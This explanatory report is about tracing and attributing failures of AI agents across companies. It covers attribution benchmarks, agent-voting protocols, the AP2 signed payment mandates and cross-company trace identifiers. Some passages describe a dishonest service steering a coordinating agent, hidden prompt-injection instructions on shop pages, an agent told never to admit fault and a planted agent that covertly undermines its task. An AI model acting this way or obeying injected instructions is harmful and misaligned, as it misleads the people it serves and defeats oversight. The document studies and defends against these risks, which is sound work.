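| What each agent wrote | Yes | Yes | Only the messages sent to the manufacturer |
| Calls to tools and their results | Yes, where available | Yes, where available | Nothing |
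| The context each agent had at each step | No | Yes | Only the order it sent |
| The agents' prompts and tools | No | Yes | The skills on the Agent Card |
| The system's design and code | No | Yes | Nothing |

Chen and colleagues measured the value of the missing information by removing it from the same runs and repeating the analysis. Their main method used an AI agent that could look up parts of the trace as needed. With the full trace, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the agents' inputs lowered them nearly as much, to 56% and 19%.

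The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 76%". This is the relative gain in finding the decisive step, and the absolute gain was about 13 percentage points. Even with the full trace, the method missed that step in seven cases out of ten. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

The researchers also let the analysing agent rerun the system from a suspected step to test whether a change would prevent the failure. Accuracy in finding the step rose to 33%, but accuracy in naming the agent hardly changed. The pump manufacturer couldn't run this test, because it doesn't control the supplier's agent, and a rerun might book a second lorry.

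Some of the failures arose where a company would know least about its partners. Roughly half came from agents that dealt with external systems or carried out concrete operations, such as browsing websites or editing code. Early mistakes were also hard to find in Magentic-One, where the method located 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. If an early mistake at one company causes a visible failure at another, the second company may have no record of the period it needs to examine.

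### Linked records in Agent-Canary-Mas

TraceElephant tests whether an investigator needs to know what each agent read. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) test whether it also helps to connect one agent's message with another agent's later action. They ran simulated business tasks over A2A and two other agent protocols. In each attack, one participant with ordinary access changed something it was allowed to control, such as its own description.

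In one example, a coordinating agent needs to know whether a manager has approved a batch of payments. A dishonest service describes itself so that the coordinator chooses it as the source. The agent that handles payments may then trust the service's answer and prepare the batch, or check the approval elsewhere and stop. A record of the messages shows the service's answer, but may not show whether any agent relied on it.

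Liu and colleagues gave the same model two versions of the record for each harmful run. One contained only the protocol's own records. The other also linked the choice of a participant to what that participant delivered, which agent used the result and what changed afterwards. They scored the model's answers with F1, which falls when the model blames agents that were not at fault or misses ones that were. Average F1 rose from 29.7% with the protocol's records to 95.5% with the linked records.

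The conditions were favourable because each attack had a planted culprit and the researchers had designed the linked records to follow the attack's influence. An accidental failure would probably be harder to explain. The experiment also varied the kind of evidence available but not which company held it. Still, the low score with protocol records suggests that companies using A2A would need additional infrastructure to attribute failures well.

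### POIROT asks the agents to vote

In the experiments above, one outside model reads the evidence. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead ask the agents that did the job to find the source of the failure themselves. In their protocol, POIROT, a separate model first reads a description of the system and lists every component where a failure could start, including equipment and people. Each agent then receives the parts of the log that involve it and writes a report on its own behaviour and what it observed of the others.

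In the full protocol, the agents next read a summary of all the reports and question one another. Each agent then votes privately for one or more components, or for none, and a program adds up the votes.

The researchers tested POIROT on Who&When and on a new benchmark called BLAME, which has two simulated workplaces. In RehabTeam, three agents plan treatment for children who use a walking robot. Faults can come from an agent, the robot's sensors or a pushy parent, and some runs contain several. In TradingAgents, 12 agents analyse a share and decide whether to buy it, and each run has one planted fault.

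They tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. In each run, all the agents and the single outside evaluator used for comparison ran on the same model. They also had the agents vote at different points to see which stages of the protocol helped. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method named all the faulty agents and no others.

| Benchmark and model | Single evaluator | Vote after own report | Vote after reading all reports | Full protocol with questioning |
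|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek | 31 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek | 17 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek | 54 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

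When the agents wrote only their own reports before voting, they beat the single evaluator in all nine tests, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Writing the report helped some models considerably. When GPT-OSS 20B agents in TradingAgents voted straight from the log, they accused an average of 7.6 of the 15 possible components. After writing a report, more than half accused none, and almost three-quarters of the remaining votes included the faulty component. The group's accuracy rose from 37% to 67%.

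However, the comparison with the single evaluator somewhat favors POIROT, which may explain some of POIROT's advantage. The vote-counting program is given the number of faulty components and names exactly that many. The evaluator has to work out the number itself, and its answer counts as wrong if it includes even one innocent component. The voting agents also processed 5 to 23 times as much text.

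### Why sharing the reports made the votes worse

In TradingAgents, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B when the agents read each other's reports before voting. A feed in the simulated market data supplied company results from after the simulation date. This was harmless, but many agents mentioned it in their reports, which drew attention to the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed.

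An agent voting alone usually named the component with the planted fault. After reading the shared summary, it often kept that vote but also blamed the Fundamentals Analyst. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of the votes kept the faulty component and added one that was not faulty. Because almost all the agents added the same component, it could receive as many votes as the faulty one, or more. With these two models, sharing the reports turned about half of all cases from right to wrong and corrected none.

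Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that the agents had stopped looking for the cause of the failure and were listing whatever seemed unusual. The summary may have encouraged this, because it listed the components that several agents had flagged. The researchers suggest testing a version without that list.

Sharing had little effect on accuracy in the other two benchmarks, where no harmless oddity attracted so much attention. But with sharing, the agents agreed with one another more often in all nine tests. Their agreement was not strong confirmation, because they had read the same summary.

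When the agents questioned one another, their disagreement increased again in most tests, but their accuracy in TradingAgents didn't return to its original level. In RehabTeam, the questioning made the results worse with every model. It was also the most expensive stage.

### Private votes between companies

POIROT's agents had nothing to gain from blaming one another. By contrast, if the supplier's agent admits that it misread the deadline, the supplier may have to pay for the manufacturer's lost shift. The supplier could instruct its agent never to accuse itself, and a private vote would make that instruction harder to notice.

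In TradingAgents, the Bull Researcher is supposed to argue for buying a share. In some runs, a planted fault made it appear to do so while undermining the case. The full protocol identified this agent as the faulty one in only 3 of 51 runs. The researchers had not told the agent to deceive the later inquiry, so a company that also wanted to hide its agent's fault could be harder to catch.

Counting votes would also be a problem. The parts order involves two agents, one for each trading company, so if each accuses the other, the vote is tied. A larger company might run ten agents in a transaction and outvote a partner with one. Giving each company a single vote would remove that advantage, but two companies that accuse each other would still tie. The carrier has no agent and so no vote, although the others could accuse it.

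The protocol also needs a complete list of possible culprits before anyone votes. If the supplier has secretly passed the work to a foundry, the manufacturer can't put the foundry on the list. The supplier could add it, but that would reveal the subcontracting.

One part of POIROT may still be useful. Each company could have its agent write an account from its own records before seeing the other company's. That would keep a mistaken suspicion at one company from influencing the other and make it harder for either to adjust its story to fit the other's evidence. A neutral investigator could then check both accounts against the logs. The companies could still lie or edit their logs, so the investigator would have to weigh the evidence rather than count accusations.

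### Applying the results to separate companies

No published experiment appears to have divided the logs of a failed job by company and measured how well each company could find the faulty agent. POIROT comes closest in one respect, because each agent reviews only its own part of the log, much as each company in a chain sees only part of the record. But POIROT didn't test the same voting method with every agent reading the full log, so its results can't show how much accuracy the agents lost by seeing only part of it. All the partial logs were also genuine and available, which companies can't assume of each other's records.

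TraceElephant gives good reason to expect that missing inputs would make attribution harder between companies too, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Chen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information for every agent, whereas the manufacturer would have its own agent's full context but almost nothing from inside the supplier's system. It might therefore find its own agent's mistakes about as well as with full records. But if the decisive step was the supplier's call to the carrier, the manufacturer's record wouldn't contain that step, so no analyst could identify it from that record alone.

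Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that how agents work together affects which failures anyone can observe and attribute. Company boundaries limit this further. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes reducing dependence on logs by building traceability into the text agents generate. Such text could carry evidence to another company even if the logs stayed private, but only if the supplier chose to use the method.

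Researchers could begin to fill the gap with existing data. TraceElephant labels every step with the agent that acted, so they could assign the agents to imaginary companies, hide each company's internal records from the others, and compare the verdicts based on each company's view with those based on the combined records. To study dishonesty, they would need a separate experiment in which agents lose something when they accept the blame.

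## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed evidence of what a buyer authorised

A company that may have to pay for a failure can edit its log before showing it to anyone. Payment companies are trying to prevent such edits to the record of what a buyer allowed an agent to purchase.

Aashis Luitel describes the problem in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A shopper asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. These records may all be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, like the ones thieves stole from Drift. The shopper may have approved that token weeks earlier for purchases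 in general.

The agent must be able to prove to the merchant that it may order these goods, and to the card issuer that it may charge this amount to this card. Neither proof requires the full conversation between shopper and agent, which may include details of the shopper's health or finances.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply this proof. Under AP2, the agent gives each company a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the buyer authorised the agent to buy. AP2 can extend A2A, whose own messages are unsigned. It can also extend MCP and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles catalogues and checkouts. The current version is 0.2, from April 2026. Older guides describe the first version's "intent" and "cart" mandates, which PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported at the launch.

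### How the signatures work

AP2 uses the same kind of digital signature as A2A's signed cards. If someone changes the price in a signed mandate by a cent, the check against the signer's public key fails. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer read the mandate carefully or understood it.

AP2 also uses hashes, which are digital fingerprints that in practice are never the same for two different documents. Both mandates for a purchase contain the hash of the merchant's basket, so anyone who holds both can confirm that they belong together. This doesn't depend on one company keeping a list, unlike in the order for valve housings, where only the supplier knew which three order numbers belonged to the transaction.

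Hashes can also hide information. If a buyer approves two models of shoe from two shops, the agent can show each shop only that shop's name and the model it is selling, and replace the other entries with hashes. The signature remains valid, and neither shop learns which competitor the buyer considered. This technique is called selective disclosure.

### The types of mandate

A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, either can be open, stating limits for a future purchase, or closed, stating the details of one purchase.

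| Mandate | When it is needed | Who signs it | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The agent buys alone | The buyer, or the agent's provider on the buyer's behalf | Allowed merchants, items and quantities; the agent's public key | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | The agent buys alone | The buyer, or the agent's provider on the buyer's behalf | Limits on the amount, payees and payment methods; the agent's public key | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
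| Closed Checkout Mandate | Every purchase | The buyer or the agent's provider if the buyer approves the final basket; otherwise the agent | The basket as signed by the merchant, and its hash | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Every purchase | The buyer or the agent's provider if the buyer approves the final basket; otherwise the agent | Payee, exact amount, payment method and the hash of the basket | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

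The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment details. The payment processor collects the money for the merchant. One company can fill several of these roles.

When the buyer is present, the merchant signs the basket first. The agent then writes both closed mandates and sends them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that shows them to the buyer and asks for approval. The trusted surface might be a wallet app, a browser or a separate part of the agent's own app, but it must run without a language model. Otherwise the agent could show the buyer one purchase and get a signature for another.

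The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two kinds of signature for the buyer's approval. The trusted surface can sign with a key linked to a credential that an outside issuer gave the buyer, or the agent's provider can sign with its own key after the buyer approves. The second kind is the provider's statement that the buyer agreed, rather than the buyer's own signature. The provider has to keep this key where the agent can't access it.

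### A $115 pair of running shoes

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to buy running shoes on its own for up to $120, and tells it that they must be a wide fit because of a foot condition. The agent finds two models that look suitable, both sold by the same two shops.

1. The buyer's phone shows the titles of the two models, the names of the shops, a quantity of one pair and a limit of $120. Neither title mentions the width. The buyer approves, and the phone signs both open mandates.
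2. The agent chooses a pair at one shop. The shop signs a basket with the model, a price of $115 and its terms for delivery and returns.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate for this basket and a closed Payment Mandate for $115.
4. The credential provider checks that the amount is within the limit and that the buyer allowed payments to this shop. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
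5. The shop checks that the model is on the buyer's list and the basket is the one it signed. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts. These must include a time, which the mandates can omit.

The shop can do its checks without knowing the $120 limit, which is in the Payment Mandate. But if it processes its own payments, it receives that mandate. It would learn the limit too late to raise the price of this pair, though it could keep the figure for the buyer's next visit.

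The limit has to mean the same thing to every company. AP2's documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $120 is written as 12,000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Two developers could read the documentation differently, much as the two agents in the parts order read "deadline" differently.

The shoes arrive in a standard width, and the buyer says they are unsuitable.

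### What the signed records settle

| Complaint | Relevant evidence in the signed records | Does it settle the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| The price exceeded the limit | A limit of $120 and a payment of $115 | Yes |
| Someone altered the basket after the sale | The basket with the shop's signature, and its hash in both closed mandates | Yes |
| The buyer never approved the limits | The signature on the open mandates | Usually, if the buyer's own key signed them |
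| The agent misread the request | The models the buyer approved | No |
| The agent favoured one shop | The chosen shop and model | No |
| The product page misled the agent | The basket, which may leave out the page's text | No |

Resolving the first two complaints means comparing documents that nobody can change unnoticed. The shop could still send a different pair from the one in the basket, but that dispute would be about what was in the parcel rather than what was in the documents.

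Forgery is harder to rule out. A thief who can unlock the buyer's phone may be able to produce a genuine signature. If the agent's provider signed on the buyer's behalf, the merchant can prove that the provider vouched for the approval. But a buyer who denies approving the purchase then has to dispute the word of the company whose agent made it.

The $120 limit also applies to each payment separately, so two purchases at $115 would both pass that check. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. The agent's software has to enforce this rule, although credential providers, card networks and payment processors may refuse a second payment. If both payments went through, the signed records would show that the agent had used one authorisation twice.

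### A misread request, a biased choice and a misleading page

The agent writes the signed mandates itself, so if it misunderstands the request, the buyer's only protection is to notice the mistake on the screen. AP2's documentation therefore overstates the protection when it presents mandates as an answer to agents that "hallucinate" a purchase. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) gives the example of a $380 flight to Denver's main airport that meets every signed limit, although the buyer meant a smaller regional airport.

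More precise limits would prevent some of these mistakes. Version 0.2 defines only two kinds of limit for the Checkout Mandate, one on merchants and one on items, but developers can add others, such as a shoe width. If a shop's software doesn't recognise a new limit, it must treat the limit as unmet, and the shop can then ask the buyer to approve the basket personally. Such limits can cover a width, which software can compare with a product's data, but not a wish such as "comfortable".

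The agent might also have chosen the $115 pair because the shop pays the agent's provider a commission. The mandates don't record commissions, the prices of the alternatives or the agent's reasons for rejecting them. Because of selective disclosure, the shop's copy may also omit the name of the other model. AP2 leaves it to the surrounding commerce protocol to establish who is behind the agent. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) describes a British trial in which the agent that took the order belonged to the restaurant chain selling the food, so its owner had an interest in what the customer bought.

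The shop's page might also have misled the agent, either by falsely claiming that the shoe fits wide feet or by including hidden instructions to choose it. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. The limits stop the agent from paying $500 or sending the money to an unapproved shop. But if the agent read the misleading page before it wrote the list of acceptable models, the wrong shoe could already be on the list the buyer approved.

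Worldpay, a payment processor, distinguishes such complaints from fraud because the buyer did authorise the agent. Who bears the loss is a separate legal question that companies are still negotiating with one another, according to an executive quoted by Fortune (2026).

### Proof of authority and a record of reasons

The mandates prove that the agent had authority to buy a pair of shoes. To find out why it bought this pair, an investigator would need the buyer's original request, the product pages as the agent read them, and the options it compared. This material was in the agent's context. The agent's provider and the model provider may each have kept it, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

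There is good reason to keep most of this material out of the mandates, since the shop and the bank don't need to know about the buyer's foot condition to complete the sale. But the buyer needs that part of the conversation to show that the agent made a mistake. Luitel suggests that the agent's provider should keep both the original request and the limits derived from it. An investigator could then see that "wide fit" was in the request but missing from the limits, without the shop receiving the request.

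This would be enough for the missing width, but a biased choice would be harder to prove because an agent's written reasons can be unreliable. A signature on the provider's log would show that nobody had changed the log since it was signed, but it wouldn't show that the reasons were true.

AP2 would have helped little with the order for valve housings. The supplier's agent could have signed a basket with the part number, quantity and price, and nobody could have altered it later. But if the basket had contained the same "deadline" field, its meaning would still have been ambiguous to the two companies. Version 0.2 does define a date limit, but it applies to payment, not delivery.

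AP2 also doesn't cover purchases that one shopping agent passes to another. Its designers think the mandates could support this, but left it out of the current version. If the manufacturer's agent hired a specialist agent to buy the housings, the two companies would need their own way to prove that the second agent had authority.

### Obtaining the mandates after a complaint

The buyer would probably complain to the card issuer about the shoes. The card network may have the Payment Mandate, with the $115 charge, but the list of approved models is in the Checkout Mandate, which the shop and the agent's provider hold. AP2's specification doesn't define how long they must keep it or how anyone can demand it. According to the specification, an automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, and the hash in the Payment Mandate could serve as the reference number, but version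 0.2 doesn't include such a mechanism.

The signatures stop the shop from altering the mandate, but the shop can still lose the mandate or store it in a way that loses the proof. To repeat the checks, an investigator needs the mandate in the exact form in which the companies exchanged it, together with any entries the agent revealed. If a shop copies the price and model into its own database and deletes the original, it no longer has the evidence that the buyer agreed to them.

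An investigator who has the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes and check that every document refers to the same purchase. Unlike the companies in the parts order, the investigator doesn't have to decide whose log to believe for this check.

### The protocols from OpenAI and Visa

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside assistants such as ChatGPT. McConnon's *AI shops, so you don't drop* reports that shoppers could buy single items from Etsy sellers at launch. The merchant receives the order, the delivery details and a payment token that only that merchant can use, up to a maximum amount. The payment provider sees the token's limits and the charge, while OpenAI has the conversation. For the shoes, the token would enforce a price limit, but in the protocol's original design the merchant doesn't receive a statement signed by the buyer. The buyer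 would depend on OpenAI's records to show what they had asked the agent for.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant decide whether to deal with an agent. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, so the merchant can tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot. The shop could use the signature to prove which agent had visited, but the signature wouldn't show whether the buyer had asked for a wide fit. Eco, a payments vendor, calls Visa's protocol and AP2 complementary. A merchant could reasonably use Visa's to identify the agent and AP2 to check its authority.

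### Purchases so far

Most of the reported live purchases are demonstrations. In 2026 an agent used a Danske Bank card to book a coffee tasting in Denmark through Mastercard's own booking site. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* lists earlier demonstrations in Ukraine, Moldova and the Netherlands. The British trial took place in a regulator's test programme and involved the purchase of nine small pizzas.

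Two other demonstrations used Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard and Google developed to be compatible with AP2. It links a buyer's identity and instructions to the agent's action in a record that the buyer, merchant and card issuer can consult, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. In the first demonstration, an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes this purchase and a Singapore pilot in which a business's agent bought digital services. In the second, a customer approved a particular flight and fare before the agent paid, according to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*. None of these accounts mentions AP2's own mandates, and the sample programs in AP2's documentation use simulated payment providers.

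The only useful figure for ordinary trade comes from Neely, who writes that in Halloween week, outside companies' agents placed four ride bookings and about 500 food orders with Uber, out of roughly 320 million orders and rides, or fewer than two in a million. The figure covers one company for one week, and Neely doesn't say which payment protocol the agents used.

Forecasts are far larger. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce by 2030. Consumers seem more cautious. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

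### Who controls the standard

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google released version 0.2 at the same time, adding support for purchases when the buyer is absent. Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will review and develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Google therefore no longer controls AP2 alone. The protocol is still a contribution to a future FIDO standard, so it may change considerably.

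Ant International, Visa and Mastercard also have agent payment protocols, and in September 2026 they were trying to make these work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Merchants don't have to adopt any of this yet. The August 2026 version of UCP makes AP2 mandates an optional extension that applies only when both the merchant and the agent's platform support it.

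EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework that could fill the gap AP2 leaves after a complaint. Its proposed Intent Services would let the companies in a card payment register what a buyer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the purchase. The card issuer could then look up the approved list of shoes without asking the shop for it. The record would include the buyer's remark about a wide fit only if someone had included it in what the buyer authorised.

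## Proposals for linking records across companies

AP2's mandates share a hash that links them to one purchase, but most calls between agents and tools have no mandate. In the order for valve housings, only the supplier could connect the three companies' reference numbers. A simple remedy is to send one number with the work, and *Trace Context* (2021), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a standard for doing this on the web. W3C first recommended it in 2020 so that monitoring tools from different vendors could follow the same request.

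### A trace identifier in the parts order

Software that follows the standard adds a header named `traceparent` to each web request. Its value has four fields separated by hyphens, as in this example from W3C: `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | A random number for the whole chain of requests, which stays the same at every step |
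| Parent ID | b7ad6b7169203331 | A number for this one request, which changes at every step |
| Flags | 01 | The sender may have recorded this request (00 means it did not) |

Suppose the manufacturer's software creates this value and sends it with the order. The supplier's software keeps the trace ID but puts a new parent ID, 00f067aa0ba902b7, in its call to the carrier. An investigator with all three logs can follow the lorry booking back to the order. The parent ID in the carrier's log matches a call in the supplier's log, which shows that the call followed from a request with the parent ID b7ad6b7169203331. That request is the manufacturer's order. Without the supplier's log, the shared trace ID would still show that the order and the booking belong together.

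The trace ID is a reference number and doesn't give anyone access to the entries it links. If the manufacturer quoted it to the carrier, the carrier could find the booking in seconds, but the standard doesn't oblige the carrier to share anything. The manufacturer also has to know whom to ask, because the header travels forward with each request and no list of recipients comes back. If the supplier had passed the order and its trace ID to a foundry, the foundry's log would contain the ID, but the manufacturer would have no reason to contact the foundry.

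A trace covers the events that follow from a single operation. If the purchasing agent asked in March where the lorry was, its software would probably start a new trace, so a seven-week order could be spread over several traces. The companies would still need an order number to group those traces.

### Restarting or dropping the trace

The supplier may not want to pass the manufacturer's trace ID to the carrier. W3C allows a company to restart a trace by replacing the trace ID with a new one. The manufacturer's log and the carrier's log would then share no identifier. The supplier could still connect them if it had logged both IDs, so the manufacturer would depend on the supplier again.

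The supplier's software might also drop the header. The carrier's software would then create its own trace ID, which the supplier might never see, and no log would contain both IDs. The investigator would have to use the booking number instead. The standard forbids dropping the header, but a company's software can ignore the standard.

Companies have good security reasons to restart traces. W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace IDs to make unrelated requests look like one transaction, or run up the victim's monitoring bill by marking many requests for recording. Monitoring vendor Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* says that a service with only public endpoints can ignore all incoming trace headers. OpenClaw's defence is narrower: when its tracing is on, it removes or replaces any trace header that a plug-in adds to a model request, so the plug-in can't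 fake the request's origin.

Confidentiality is another reason. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks three suppliers for a price under one trace ID, and all three ask the same carrier for a quote. The carrier can then tell that the three enquiries come from one customer, and it may guess that only one will lead to a booking. W3C calls such risks "theoretical rather than practical", but an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft about managing network equipment, *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), warns that outsiders could use trace headers to infer a map of a network. The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards.

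W3C recommends restarting traces selectively. The supplier could continue the traces of customers with a trading account and restart everyone else's. This would limit forgery while keeping records linked where a dispute is most likely.

### Trace identifiers in MCP

The July 2026 revision of MCP specifies that the trace identifier in a tool call, the `traceparent` value, goes in `_meta`, the part of a request that holds information about the request itself. This convention comes from the proposal SEP-414, Cole's *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (2025). Because the value is inside the message, it can also reach a tool server on the user's own computer, which may receive no web headers.

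Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) software already sent trace identifiers. The official MCP proposal explains that links between logs would break if other developers chose a slightly different field name for these identifiers. It therefore fixes the name and format, but doesn't require any company to send them.

Support for trace identifiers varies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby software kit passes the identifiers through unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing tool. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the 2.x versions of the `mcp` package send them without extra software. Google Cloud says that support for trace headers differs among its own services, so a trace can break even inside one provider's cloud.

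According to the Model Context Protocol's post on the revision, a trace can now follow a tool call from the host to the server and on to whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree in a monitoring tool. But this works only if every company sends its records to the same tool. Openlayer, which sells such a tool, states this condition for A2A calls, where the trace ID is passed in an ordinary HTTP header. The supplier and the carrier have little reason to share a monitoring service, so the supplier would probably see a tree with a branch that stops at the call to the carrier.

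A dishonest server could pass on the trace ID correctly and still hide what it did. The developer of postmark-mcp could have fully complied with SEP-414 without recording the blind copy.

MCP also reserves a field called `baggage` for information that an application sends along with the trace. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agents running on the Kubernetes cloud software, would use baggage to carry identifiers for the agent and the user who authorized it, which could help an investigator find out who was behind a call. But if the supplier's software sent baggage to the carrier without removing these identifiers, the carrier would receive them too. The proposal lets operators obscure the user's identifier. It also recommends that repeated attempts share one trace ID, which would help the carrier tell whether two similar booking requests were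 meant as one booking.

### A2A's traceability extension

Trace Context sends a number forward and leaves every record where it is, while A2A's optional traceability extension sends part of the record back to the customer. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a structured log called a ResponseTrace, which lists the steps an agent took. Each step is a call to a tool or another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear inside the first agent's step.

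In the parts order, the supplier's agent could return its acceptance with a trace showing a stock check and a call to the carrier's booking tool. If it had hired the foundry's agent, the trace could also include the call to that agent, with the foundry's steps nested inside it.

This nesting gives what Stephens and colleagues call a "complete, end-to-end view" of the work only if every agent in the chain supports the extension and reports honestly. If the supplier supports it but the foundry declines, the manufacturer would see a call to the foundry's agent with nothing inside it. The manufacturer would still learn from this partial trace that a subcontractor was involved, and perhaps whom to ask. If the foundry supports the extension but the supplier declines, the foundry's steps go to the supplier and stop there, so the manufacturer would see the same exchange as if the foundry didn't exist.

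The steps may also contain the wrong information for a dispute. *A2A Traceability Extension*, an unofficial guide by MILO, lists fields for the start and end times, the cost, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and any error. These help developers find slow or expensive steps. The list has no field for everything the agent read before acting, although having that information improved attribution in the TraceElephant experiments. The cost field could also show the manufacturer what the supplier spends on running its agent.

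Aion, a software vendor, has published a different A2A extension that is also called traceability. It works the opposite way, sending trace identifiers forward only and advising servers not to return trace information in their replies. Operators are supposed to connect the records in a shared logging system. This protects the supplier's internal steps, but the manufacturer learns nothing from it unless the two companies share such a system. A manufacturer that wants traceability from its suppliers therefore has to specify which extension it means.

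### A draft standard for auditing agents

None of these identifiers shows whether an agent was allowed to do what it did. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each record their own actions and link the records with a shared trace ID. It suggests that W3C's format could be the basis for this if it were extended to cover identity, delegation and permission.

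They describe four types of record.

| Record type | What it captures | Possible example in the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The employee asks for 400 housings by 20 March |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | The purchasing agent lets a second agent request quotes until Friday |
| Action | What happened where a call took effect | The carrier's server books the lorry |
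| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | A manager raises the agent's price ceiling |

Every record has its own ID and can point to the record that led to it. An auditor could follow these links from the lorry back to the employee's request, and read the authorisation records to see what the purchasing agent was allowed to spend at any given time. In O'Reilly's example of the financial report, a delegation record would have shown whether anyone had authorised the email agent to read the report.

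The draft also makes later edits detectable. An auditing service, separate from the agent, signs a record and registers it in a transparency log, a list that allows additions but no changes or deletions. The log issues a receipt. Suppose the supplier's agent noted on 2 February that the housings had to arrive by 20 March, and the auditing service registered a hash of that note. If the supplier later changed "arrive" to "leave" to avoid paying for the delay, the edited note would not match the hash.

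The receipt proves that the note existed in that form when the service registered it, but the agent could still have written something false. The supplier had less reason to falsify the note on 2 February than it would in March, though, because it didn't yet know the order would end in a dispute. A record can also carry an attestation, which is evidence about the system that produced the record, such as what software was running and how the operator had configured it.

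Kuehlewind and Birkholz disagree with W3C about privacy. They write that the risks of sharing trace data are "not theoretical concerns", because people already use such data to profile accounts and to scout targets for attack. Their design would also expose more than a `traceparent` header does. A company that receives the full audit information could learn roughly how large the job is, how its steps fit together and who took part earlier.

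They suggest that the manufacturer could replace the names of earlier participants with a code that only it can interpret, use a different identifier with each partner, or encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. These measures would keep the carrier from learning about the manufacturer's staff, but an investigator would need the manufacturer or the auditor to decode the link. Even a log that contains only hashes reveals that something happened at a particular time.

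The draft says it has no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for cases where all the operators collude. Companies also cannot adopt the design as a standard yet, because the May 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document that may change or be abandoned. It expires on 19 November 2026. Its field names are placeholders, and several of the specifications it would need are only proposed work items.

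### Signed log segments

Reid and colleagues propose a similar system, called federated audit infrastructure, for companies that already trade under a shared framework, such as a marketplace's rules. Each company keeps the log of its own agents, and the framework joins these logs when someone needs to reconstruct a transaction.

The design has three parts. The first is a shared identity system that links each agent to a company or person that any trading partner can check. Without it, a reconstructed trace might lead to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. The second is a shared log in which participants can detect tampering. The third is a signature from each company on the record of what its own agents did.

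The signature alone wouldn't stop the supplier from editing its own log, because the supplier holds the signing key and could sign the edited version too. But once the supplier's signed segment is in the shared log, the other participants can detect any later change. If the supplier showed the manufacturer one signed version and an insurer another, the two signatures would prove that it had given conflicting accounts.

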